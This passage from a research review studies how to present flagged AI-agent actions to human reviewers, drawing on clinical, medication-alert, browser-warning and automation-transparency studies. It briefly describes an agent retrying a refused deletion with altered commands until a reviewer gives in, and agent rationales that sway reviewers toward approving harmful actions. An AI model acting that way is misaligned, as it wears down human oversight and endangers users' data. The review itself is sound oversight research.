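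Even for these students, 44% is a rough figure. The ends of the confidence intervals for the gain and the loss give a range of about 19% to 62%. The required accuracy also depends on what the student already knew. For students whose first choice was right, explanations added 0.6 points when the AI was right and subtracted 14.4 when it was wrong, so the AI would have to be right 96% of the time for the gain to offset the loss. For students whose first choice was wrong, explanations added 13.9 points and subtracted 1.3, so an accuracy of 9% would be enough. With a less accurate AI, the gain and loss would presumably change too, because people who keep seeing errors may stop believing the explanations.

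The calculation also counts every error equally, which makes little sense for flagged actions. Suppose, for illustration, that correct attachments improved reviewers' decisions by the same 6.3 points and incorrect ones worsened them by the same 4.9 points, and that 10 of every 100 flagged actions were harmful. An agent's rationale supports approval, so it is right about the 90 harmless actions. Showing it would prevent 5.7 false rejections and cause 0.5 unsafe approvals, which is worthwhile unless an unsafe approval is more than about 12 times as bad as a false rejection. A monitor's reason for refusal would be right about only the 10 harmful actions. Showing it would catch 0.6 more harmful actions and cause 4.4 more false rejections, which is worthwhile only if an unsafe approval is more than 7 times as bad. On these numbers, it would be better to show the monitor's reason and hide the agent's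 rationale for an action that may destroy the only copy of some data. Nobody has measured whether either attachment shifts decisions by amounts like these.

Khanna and colleagues suggest explaining advice only when the AI is confident, or only to less skilled readers. They estimate that the second policy would be worth 43% more than explaining everything, but this is a projection from the experiment that no trial has tested. The first policy suits flags poorly, because a check that stops an action when its prediction is uncertain would give reviewers no explanation for the flags that most need one.

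### Practising clinicians

People with more experience than students might use explanations better. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause in each patient.

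In the experiment described in Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data*, 457 clinicians each judged two cases alone and then six with AI predictions. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a model with a built-in bias. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations showing what the model had relied on.

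Clinicians working alone were 73% accurate, according to The Hospitalist. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them, Healthcare Dive reports. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The explanations gave clinicians an opportunity to catch the error. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models relying on features irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the image only showed which areas the model had used, and clinicians had to work out for themselves that this made the prediction unreliable.

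Trajectory context could fail in the same way. In the storage folder example, the reviewer has to notice from the log that the agent never checked the scheduler, and understand why that matters. The missing check is explicit in the uncertainty source.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For some patients, the doctors saw only the records. For others, they also saw either the doses other doctors had given, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggested doses with an explanation.

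The suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from the dose chosen by doctors who saw only the record. With the explanation, the shift was 85 millilitres an hour. For the blood-pressure drug, the shift was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors spent about as long on each patient with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79), so they probably didn't study it much.

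This result provides little evidence about overreliance, because experts disagree about the right doses and the researchers could not sort the suggestions into right and wrong. The explanation tested was also very limited. The AI groups patients by similarity and assigns a dose to each group. The explanation listed the five features in which a patient was most typical of the group, which explains the grouping but not the dose. Some doctors commented that the listed features made no physiological sense.

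How useful the doctors rated the explanation also did not predict how closely they followed the explained suggestions. Asking reviewers which attachment they find helpful may therefore be a poor way to learn which one changes their decisions.

Nagendran and colleagues also discuss a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues on a tool that helps clinicians choose antidepressants. Some of the tool's recommendations were deliberately poor, and, as in the X-ray study, explanations did not keep clinicians from being misled by bad advice.

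### Why the results differ

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, but correct explanations did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared members of the public with primary care physicians. Explanations from a language model made the public more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, while the physicians benefited in both cases.

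| Study | Participants | Explanation | Effect of explaining right advice | Effect of explaining wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | Written reasons | 6.3 points better | 4.9 points worse |
| Teng and colleagues | Medical students | AI explanations, some misleading | No significant gain | Worse |
| Xu and colleagues | The public | Text from a language model | Better | Worse |
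| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Text from a language model | Better | Better |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | Images of what the model relied on | 1.5 points better | 2.3 points better, not significant |

Part of the disagreement comes from how much room people have to improve. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and it could hardly have been large because so few errors were left. The same limit may apply to the intensive-care doctors, who may already have followed the AI's suggestion as far as they were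 willing to. Good evidence is also scarce in this field, since the review judged only eight of its studies, about 16%, to be at low risk of bias.

Some favourable results come from experiments that left out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped people judging sore throat cases remotely, but all of the advice was correct. Khanna and colleagues would have reported a gain of 6.3 points and no loss if they had tested only correct advice. Testing an agent's rationale only on harmless actions would make the rationale look good for the same reason.

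Written reasons changed people's answers more than highlighted images or lists of features did, for better and for worse. Written reasons connect the facts of a case to a conclusion, so a reader who has no firm opinion can adopt the argument. With a highlighted patch on an X-ray, readers have to build the argument themselves, and many apparently don't. However, no experiment in the table gave the same clinicians the same advice with both kinds of explanation, so differences in the people and the tasks could also account for this pattern.

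Expertise has a less consistent effect. The physicians in the skin study coped well with wrong AI advice that came with an explanation, and Nagendran and colleagues mention an X-ray study in which explanations improved the accuracy of doctors from other specialties but not of specialists. But they also cite a study of 50 general practitioners, only 10% of whom correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a press report on what appears to be the published version of the skin study, warns that explanations may be too persuasive, but the study's abstract applies that warning to the public and not to the physicians.

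Among the medical students, explanations even seemed to do more harm to those with more skill. Khanna and colleagues grouped the students by how accurate and how confident they were before seeing the advice. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced the share of points that accurate but unsure students put on the right drug by 12.4 percentage points, from 22.4% to 10.0%. For inaccurate but confident students, the share fell by 3.7 percentage points, from 8.6% to 4.9%, but it also had less room to fall. This analysis was exploratory, and in the draft's regression the extra harm to more accurate students is not statistically significant. If the effect is real, a persuasive rationale could mislead system administrators who suspect a problem with a deletion but are not sure.

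The order in which people see information may matter at every level of skill. Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's suggestion first made both the public and physicians do worse when the AI was wrong. This is another reason to show reviewers a machine's opinion last, although the prescribing experiment suggests that doing so offers limited protection.

Reviewers of flagged actions can often check a claim they doubt, which is the biggest difference between their task and these clinical cases. A reviewer who doubts that a folder is unused can open the scheduler and look, whereas a student who suspected that the AI had chosen the wrong drug could only think harder about the same exam question. In the maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made this kind of check easy, which most of the clinical explanations did not do. The clinical results are therefore a better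 guide to how reviewers respond to an agent's rationale than to how they respond to an attachment that names a fact they can look up. The results also apply to flags that depend on judgement, such as whether the user would miss some old drafts.

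## Alerts in working hospitals and web browsers

Clinicians who answer written cases have time to read whatever comes with them, but in a clinic, an alert interrupts other work while a patient waits. The best-known example is the medication alert. When a doctor enters a prescription in a patient's electronic record, the software compares the new drug with the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies. If the combination matches a rule, a warning window opens before the order goes through. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or override the warning and go ahead. Many systems ask the doctor to pick a reason for the override from a list.

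A medication alert is much like a flag with a monitor's reason attached, and overriding it is like approving the flagged action. The main difference is that the doctor chose the drug and already had a reason for it when the alert appeared. A reviewer, who did not choose the agent's action, may be easier to sway toward approval or rejection.

### What an override rate can show

Doctors override most of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier estimates of 49% to 96%. *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) found an override rate of 95.1% for drug interaction alerts, even after intensive efforts to improve them and reduce their number.

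Override rates like these could mean that nobody reads the alerts, or that most alerts are false alarms. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 alerts concern a prescription that would hurt the patient. A prescriber who cancels exactly those 50 orders overrides 95% of the alerts, and so does one who cancels 50 orders at random and catches only two or three of the harmful ones. Somebody has to examine the individual orders to tell the two prescribers apart.

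Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in American primary care and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so it doesn't represent prescribers in general. The override rate alone would not have shown that nearly a third of these overrides were judged to be mistakes.

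The reasons doctors give are not a reliable substitute for this kind of check. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode 92%. The most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27%), so in about 60% of overrides the doctors claimed to be taking the alert's advice while still prescribing the drugs. But when Slight and colleagues checked the records of 121 patients whose prescribers had promised to monitor them, they found that only 43 had been monitored.

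A reviewer deciding whether the agent may delete the storage folder might want a similar middle course, such as copying the folder elsewhere first. If the flag offers only "allow" and "refuse", the record will show an ordinary approval whether the reviewer made the copy or promised to and did not. Researchers who count approvals could not tell these cases apart.

HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* describes a framework that Allison McCoy and colleagues proposed for scoring alerts. It separates successful alerts, justifiable overrides, failures to follow good advice, and unintended harm from the alert itself. They tried it on alerts about drugs for patients with acute kidney injury. Flagging an AI agent's action can cause similar harm if it stops the agent halfway through a task.

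### Adding the patient's test results

One explanation for high override rates is that alerts are too general. Duke and Bolchini (2011), in *A Successful Model and Visual Design for Creating Context-Aware Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, pointed out that the danger of combining two drugs depends on the patient's other illnesses and risk factors, which standard alerts leave out. They designed alerts that include the relevant facts from the patient's record.

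Duke, Li and Dexter (2012), in *Adherence to drug–drug interaction alerts in high-risk patients*, ran a six-month randomised trial with 1,029 outpatient doctors. They tested alerts about drug combinations that can cause hyperkalaemia, an excess of potassium in the blood that can be fatal. One group saw the usual alerts. The other group's alerts also showed the patient's latest results for potassium and for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. The researchers counted patients as high-risk if their potassium was above 5.0 mEq/l or their creatinine was at least 1.5 mg/dl.

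The table gives the share of alerts that doctors followed.

| Patients | Usual alert | Alert with test results |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Normal risk | 18.6% | 14.6% |

Doctors who saw the test results followed the alert significantly less often for patients at normal risk (p < 0.01), but the results made no significant difference for high-risk patients (p = 0.71). Knowing that a patient was at high risk should have made doctors follow the alert more often, but even with the test results the rates differed only slightly (15.3% against 14.6%).

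Treating prescriptions for high-risk patients as harmful actions and the others as harmless ones gives a rough estimate of sensitivity. Sensitivity (d') was −0.07 with the usual alert and 0.03 with the test results, both practically zero. The criterion rose from 0.93 to 1.04, so doctors who saw the results were slightly more willing to go ahead. This classification is crude, since many high-risk patients would have come to no harm, but the figures show no clear improvement in judgement.

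The drop among normal-risk patients may have been sensible. A normal potassium result is a good reason to think the combination is safe for the moment, and some doctors apparently read the results that way. This counts against the simplest explanation of the trial's outcome, that doctors closed the window without looking. But it is unclear why abnormal results didn't make them more cautious.

The test results did seem informative. Pharmacy Times' *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* (2013), a commentary by two pharmacy professors, describes a check of the trial's patient records. Among the ten patients with the highest potassium whose doctors had overridden the alert, four developed hyperkalaemia, and two of those four needed hospital treatment. None of the ten patients with the lowest potassium developed it. With so few patients, the difference could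 be due to chance, but it is what one would expect from the drugs' known effects.

In their commentary, the two professors suggest that the alerts looked too routine. When a patient was in real danger, the doctor saw the same kind of window as for anyone else, but with a number added. They recommend naming the possible outcome, fatal hyperkalaemia, and using colours or icons to show urgency. For patients whose potassium is already high, they suggest requiring the doctor to justify the prescription before it can go through.

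The doctors may also have acted on the results in ways the trial didn't count. It measured only whether they prescribed the combination, so a doctor who lowered the dose or ordered another blood test a week later still counted as having ignored the alert. Some may already have known the results before they saw the alert. Slight and colleagues checked whether doctors kept their promises to monitor patients, and their findings suggest that precautions explain only part of the trial's result.

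The trial suggests that attaching relevant evidence to a flag may not improve reviewers' decisions. The doctors were trained to interpret potassium results and had the patient's result in front of them when they decided. A reviewer who sees the exact arguments of a delete command is at best equally well placed to judge it. The trial didn't test an alert that stated what the result meant, such as that the patient's potassium was already too high for the combination to be safe. In the storage folder example, the closest equivalent to such an alert would be the uncertainty source.

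### Using the data to decide when to interrupt

Software can also use test results to decide whether to show an alert at all. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, developed such rules because most alerts probably fail to reflect the patient's situation. *Evaluation of Context-Specific Alerts for Potassium-Increasing Drug-Drug Interactions* describes a hospital system that applied the idea to drug combinations that raise potassium, the same danger as in the Duke trial. Previously, every risky combination triggered the strongest alert, which told doctors never to prescribe the two drugs together. In the new system, the patient's data determined whether doctors saw that alert, a milder one advising them to monitor potassium, or nothing.

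This approach improves the check rather than the information attached to its alerts. If the software discards false alarms correctly, a larger share of the remaining alerts will concern real danger, and doctors will have better reason to take them seriously. But nobody reviews the cases it discards. A rule that hides an alert because the last potassium result was normal will also hide it when that result is a year old, unless the rule takes the date into account. An agent check that stopped flagging deletions of apparently unused folders could fail in a similar way, because it has no access to the scheduler and can't account for scheduled jobs that use those folders.

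Alerts based on test results can change decisions. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a systematic review of alerts in pharmacies, includes a randomised trial of alerts that checked prescriptions against laboratory results. In the alert group, 33% of 3,639 prescriptions were for an unsuitable drug or dose, against 49% of 3,796 under usual care. The effect is large, but showing what an attachment adds requires comparing two versions of an alert, as the Duke trial did, rather than comparing alerts with usual care.

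The way an alert is delivered can matter as much as its content. Tolan, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) studied a comment added to blood results when they suggested acute kidney injury, in *The Impact of Outpatient Laboratory Alerting Mechanisms in Patients with AKI*. The comment improved recognition of the condition and shortened the time to a repeat test. When the hospital also emailed the clinician who had ordered the test, more patients stopped taking drugs that can harm the kidneys.

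### Repeated alerts

Alert fatigue, which people often blame for high override rates, covers at least two mechanisms. Clinicians may receive too much information to pick out the useful alerts, or they may gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. Overloaded clinicians need fewer useless alerts, while those who have grown used to an alert might respond again if its appearance changed.

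Ancker and colleagues looked for both mechanisms in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The records included about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. For the typical clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the clinician had already seen the same one for the same patient that year.

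Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If that pattern holds at higher numbers, acceptance would be about two-thirds lower with three extra reminders. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

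The team found no sign that clinicians gradually began to ignore new reminders, since acceptance of six newly introduced ones did not show the expected early peak and steady decline. Six is a small sample, though, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Repeats may be linked to low acceptance because declined reminders come back. If a clinician declines a reminder about a flu vaccine, the patient remains unvaccinated and the reminder may return at the next visit. Clinicians who decline more reminders will then see more repeats, even if repetition has no effect on them. The study observed ordinary practice and did not vary the number of repeats, so it can't show how much of the association arises this way.

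For drug alerts, the results were similar in size but mostly not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these alerts, so acceptance had little room to fall. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%. Bryant and colleagues, whose physicians saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day, found no significant correlation between the number of alerts a physician received and the physician's override rate. They doubted that fatigue explained their result and questioned the premises of the alerts.

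Agents can also trigger repeat flags. If a reviewer refuses to let an agent delete the storage folder, the agent may try again with a slightly different command. Presenting this as a new question makes the reviewer redo the same work, and on the third attempt they may give in. Hiding the repeat would be dangerous if the new command deletes something else. A flag could instead provide useful trajectory context by showing that the reviewer refused a similar action earlier and marking what has changed.

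### What clinicians ask for

Recent studies of explanations in clinical alerts have mostly asked clinicians what they would like to see. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The interviewers showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's condition will set off a hospital's early-warning system. The prototype showed each prediction alongside the three factors that had contributed most to it, according to one of two explanation methods.

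The clinicians wanted to see trends in vital signs, the patient's history and other illnesses. They found facts such as length of stay not very useful, because they already knew it was a risk. Seven asked for short, optional explanations, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. Some suggested that the alert should name a likely cause, such as sepsis, instead of just reporting an abnormal temperature or heart rate.

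Six clinicians said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient's condition and the decision are. Two said it depends on experience, with junior staff needing explanations more than senior staff. Seven valued explanations that matched their own understanding of the patient, but four saw value in a plausible explanation that could either support or challenge their view. An explanation of a flagged action can't correct a reviewer's mistake if it always matches what the reviewer already thinks.

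In one scenario, the two methods produced conflicting explanations. In one explanation, the main factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while the other included none of the right factors. The clinicians mostly accepted this because they would examine the patient anyway, and six said that accurate predictions mattered more to them than accurate explanations. But every prediction in the scenarios was correct, so the interviews can't show whether a strange explanation would have helped these clinicians recognise a false alarm, which is what reviewers need an explanation for.

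In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) compared mock-ups of alerts with and without cited evidence. They surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians at an American hospital network and interviewed 11. The mock-ups suggested replacing one intravenous fluid with another for certain patients with infections. Seven of the 11 interviewees preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the supporting study over a short recommendation, and another two wanted a short message with a link.

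With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion these seven represent runs from about 35% to 85%. The mock-ups in each pair also differed in several ways, and everyone saw the pairs in the same order. A preference for the fuller version could therefore reflect its length, its wording or the link. The researchers describe the results as a measure of acceptability, not of what clinicians would do with a real alert.

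Both studies measured which alerts clinicians preferred, but neither tested whether those alerts helped them stop more harmful treatments or reject fewer good ones. Nagendran and colleagues found that intensive-care doctors' ratings of an explanation did not predict how closely they followed the advice, which is a reason for caution about relying on preferences. People can also prefer features that would make a flag worse. Ten of Darla and colleagues' 11 interviewees preferred alerts that they could choose to open, but a flag has to hold the action until someone decides. Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI, but a reviewer who doesn't know that a model wrote the monitor's reason is less able to judge how far to trust it.

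Asking clinicians what an alert changed gets closer to their actual decisions, though it still relies on self-report. In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System Designed to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) surveyed staff at a Philadelphia hospital soon after real alerts about their patients. Among respondents, 30% of nurses and 9% of providers, the staff who order treatment, said the alert had changed how they managed the patient. About half of the nurses and 30% of the providers responded, and they may have differed from those who didn't.

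Whether 9% is too low depends on how often the alerts were right. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, describe an evaluation of a different, widely used sepsis model in 38,455 hospital stays. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its positive predictions were correct. With alerts like those, providers who changed treatment after 9% of them could be acting on most of the correct alerts or on none. The survey answers can't show which, for the same reason that an override rate can't.

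### Telling people what to do

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue for a move from "explainability" to "actionability", meaning that alerts should guide clinicians' responses rather than explain how the model weighed its inputs. Their protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, describes VITAL-MD, a trial in four South Korean hospitals of software that uses four vital signs to estimate a patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Explanations of such predictions often list how much each input raised or lowered the score. Kim and colleagues contend that these lists don't show clinicians what to do, and cite research in which clinicians in acute care found them unhelpful. They plan to study how quickly alerts lead to steps such as a specialist consultation or a transfer to intensive care.

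The argument is reasonable, but the trial won't test it. The four hospitals switched from conventional warning scores to the new software at different times, in random order. The comparison can show whether the software prevents cardiac arrests, but not whether an alert with instructions works better than one with weightings. The alert prompts a hospital response team to review the patient and recommends that staff reassess the patient's care, but it doesn't prescribe a treatment. Some of the protocol's authors work for VUNO, which makes the software. Recruitment ended in March 2026, and the first results are expected in 2027.

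Under the protocol, each hospital set the threshold so that the software would produce about as many alerts as the old system, and the software suppresses repeat alerts for the same patient on the same day. If the trial succeeds, these choices may be part of the reason.

Kim and colleagues also describe two earlier trials. In one, displaying patients' predicted risk did not improve their outcomes, while in the other, a system based on concerns that nurses had recorded in patient notes reduced deaths. This contrast fits the finding by Tolan and colleagues that a comment on a test result had less effect than a comment and an email together, but the two systems differed in too many ways to show that prompts work where displays fail.

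An instruction can either replace a person's judgement or support it. A reviewer told to "Refuse this deletion" has to trust the check. If the instruction is instead "Search the scheduler's settings for this folder's name before you decide", the reviewer has to find out something the check couldn't, and can then correctly approve or refuse the deletion depending on what they find. One senior doctor interviewed by Rahman and colleagues drew a similar line, and would trust a tool to list which patients to see first but not to choose their drugs or doses.

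### Browser warnings

Studies of whether people obey warnings have been far larger in web browsers than in hospitals. A browser may interrupt someone with a warning when they are about to open a page on a list of known malicious sites. It may also show an SSL warning when it can't confirm that the connection is private and that the site is the one the user asked for. SSL is an older name for the technology that secures web connections. An attacker can cause an SSL warning, but so can a site owner who forgot to renew a security certificate, the digital document that proves the site's identity.

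Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured responses to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of malicious-site warnings in Firefox and about a quarter in Chrome, although many security researchers had believed that people ignore browser warnings. They continued past a third of SSL warnings in Firefox but 70.2% of those in Chrome.

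The gap between the two browsers shows how much can depend on things other than the danger. The warnings looked different and took different numbers of clicks to dismiss. Firefox could also save a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again, so Chrome's figure may include more repeat decisions about the same site. The browsers' users may also have differed. Because users weren't randomly assigned to a browser, the study can't show how much each factor contributed.

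In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) tried to design an SSL warning for Chrome that people would both understand and follow. They used simple, brief language and named specific risks, such as the theft of passwords or credit card details. They tested understanding with short surveys on topics such as who might be behind the threat and what information was at risk, and they tested behaviour with a field experiment among Chrome users.

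The team that designed a new warning for Chrome said they had failed to produce one that people understood well, but the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The team attributed the rise to "opinionated design", which makes the safe choice look like the obvious one. The new warning had a bright button for returning to safety and put the option to continue behind a less noticeable link. Chrome adopted the design for all users.

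The result is good if most people who see the warning are in danger, or if turning back does them little harm. Otherwise it may not be. Suppose 20 of 1,000 SSL warnings mark a real attack, and the new design makes an additional 30% of people turn back whether or not there is an attack. It would protect six more people from attack and keep 294 more from a harmless site. That is worthwhile only if falling for an attack is at least 49 times as bad as losing access to a page. It may well be, since a stolen password can do serious harm and people can often visit the page later.

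A design like this makes people readier to refuse (a lower criterion) without necessarily making them better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones (higher sensitivity). The browser counts can't separate the two effects, because they record whether people continued but not whether the site was dangerous. A flag with a large "refuse" button and a small, hidden "allow" link would probably also make reviewers refuse more often. This design might suit an action that nobody can undo, especially when the reviewer has no way to check it. But while a user who is kept from a web page can usually find another, a user whose agent can't free up disk space still has a full disk and may look for a way to turn the flags off.

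People who obey a warning are only as accurate as the system that raised it and will repeat all of its false alarms, while people who can judge the action may correct some of them. For the storage folder, a design could make refusal the easy choice and still put the scheduler's settings one click away, so that a reviewer who wants to allow the deletion sees the missing evidence first.

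## Experiments that show people predicted outcomes and uncertainty

Medication alerts and browser warnings signal possible danger, but they rarely predict what will happen in the specific case or explain why that prediction could be wrong. A safety check that simulates an agent's actions could do both. The closest experiments studied operators who supervise drones, ships and power plants and often have to accept or reject a computer-generated plan.

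### Three levels of information about a plan

In this research, a display is "transparent" if it shows the operator how the automation works. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on such displays. Eight used the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next.

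The model has three levels. Level 1 shows the plan and its goal, level 2 adds the reasoning behind it, and level 3 adds the projected outcome and how uncertain it is. For the storage folder, level 1 would show the delete command and its purpose, to free up space. Level 2 would add that the folder has had no new files for 41 days. Level 3 would add that the deletion will free 212 gigabytes and that the simulation had no access to the job scheduler.

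Each level includes the ones below it, and all 17 experiments added information in this way. So if operators do better with level 3 than with level 1, the cause could be the reasoning, the forecast, the stated uncertainty or some combination.

One experiment in the review came closer to testing a forecast by itself. Participants supervised a simple robot whose messages described what it had detected and how it was moving. Adding the expected outcome ("in order to avoid a collision") did not improve their situation awareness. Participants also reported a higher workload with fuller messages, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. But this forecast was trivial, since anyone who sees a robot turn away from an obstacle can guess why. A reviewer would learn something new from a forecast that a deletion will break tonight's reports.

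### Accepting or rejecting a plan

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an automated planner recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At each level, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the recommended plan wrong in three missions. An agent makes a similar mistake if it proposes a deletion without considering the user's instruction to keep the nightly reports running.

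Performance and trust increased with transparency, but workload and response times did not. Each participant saw only three wrong plans at each transparency level, so the number they rejected is a coarse measure of how well they catch errors.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. A program called the Recommender advised them which vehicle to choose and was wrong on a quarter of the missions. For half of the missions, students saw a basic display, roughly level 1, which showed how much weight the program gave each criterion. For the other half, they saw a full display covering all three levels, with bar graphs of the program's predictions of how conditions such as rain would change each vehicle's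 scores. About half of the students also saw a label showing how confident the program was.

The table gives the averages that Tatasciore and colleagues report. Their c has the opposite sign to the one in the table, where a higher value means a stronger tendency to approve, as it does for flags.

| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | d' | c | Decision time | Workload (1 to 10) |
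|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | 0.23 | 11.9 s | 4.6 |
| Full | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | 0.40 | 10.7 s | 4.3 |
| Basic, with confidence | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | 0.27 | 11.4 s | 4.5 |
| Full, with confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | 0.39 | 10.7 s | 4.2 |

Without confidence labels, the full display cut wrongful rejections of correct plans from 15% to 9%, and people decided faster and with less effort. But they caught no more of the wrong plans, so sensitivity rose only because they accepted more of the correct ones. If the same happened with flags, reviewers would interrupt harmless work less often but approve just as many harmful actions.

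This is disappointing because participants could have seen the errors. When the Recommender did not account for rain on a vehicle's route, the map showed the rain but the graph had no symbol for it. In other cases the graph had the symbol, but the number beside it was wrong. A forecast for the storage folder has the same kind of gap as the graph without a rain symbol if it omits the nightly job.

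The advice may also not have helped participants when they used the basic display. Those who saw no confidence labels made the right choice on about 82% of missions with the basic display and 87% with the full one. The same people had scored 84% without advice during training, although they had less practice then.

Tatasciore and colleagues describe similar results from two of their group's earlier experiments. One, from 2023, gave participants other tasks at the same time. The other, *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), put them under time pressure. In both, fuller displays improved sensitivity, mainly because people accepted more correct plans, and also made people more inclined to agree. Neither experiment found a change in workload.

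In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. Fuller displays helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected unreliable advice, but not when they expected reliable advice. A reviewer who has learned that nearly all flagged actions are harmless is more like the participants who expected reliable advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, fuller displays lowered both correct rejections and sensitivity.

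The newest study, *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), suggests that how much people benefit from such displays may also depend on how well they control their attention.

Van de Merwe and colleagues report more positive results. Among the experiments where participants responded to proposals, three found that transparency helped them accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, and one found no effect. None found a change in workload. Response times rose in one experiment, fell in two and stayed the same in another.

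The review also states that no experiment found a decline in decision accuracy. This conflicts with Tatasciore and colleagues' account of the 2021 experiment, which the review cites. Both could be right if accuracy in the review means the total number of correct decisions, which can rise when people agree more often even if they catch fewer errors.

In another experiment in the review, airline pilots who saw more of the automation's reasoning verified its proposed plans less often. Skipping verification saves time when a plan is sound but removes a safeguard when it isn't.

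### Why simulators may flatter these displays

Participants in simulator experiments learn to read the display before the test begins. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment watched a 20-minute presentation, practised on 20 missions, and found out after every later mission whether they had chosen correctly. The user of an AI agent usually gets no such training, and may never learn whether an action they refused would have done any harm. The students were not professionals, and neither were the participants in 12 of the 17 experiments in the review.

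The experiment's design also guaranteed that the displays were accurate. The researchers had programmed the Recommender's mistakes, so the graphs correctly showed what it had calculated, and the map always showed the fact it had left out. A language model's forecast may be wrong, and the reviewer of the folder deletion has nothing like the map to check it against unless they open the scheduler.

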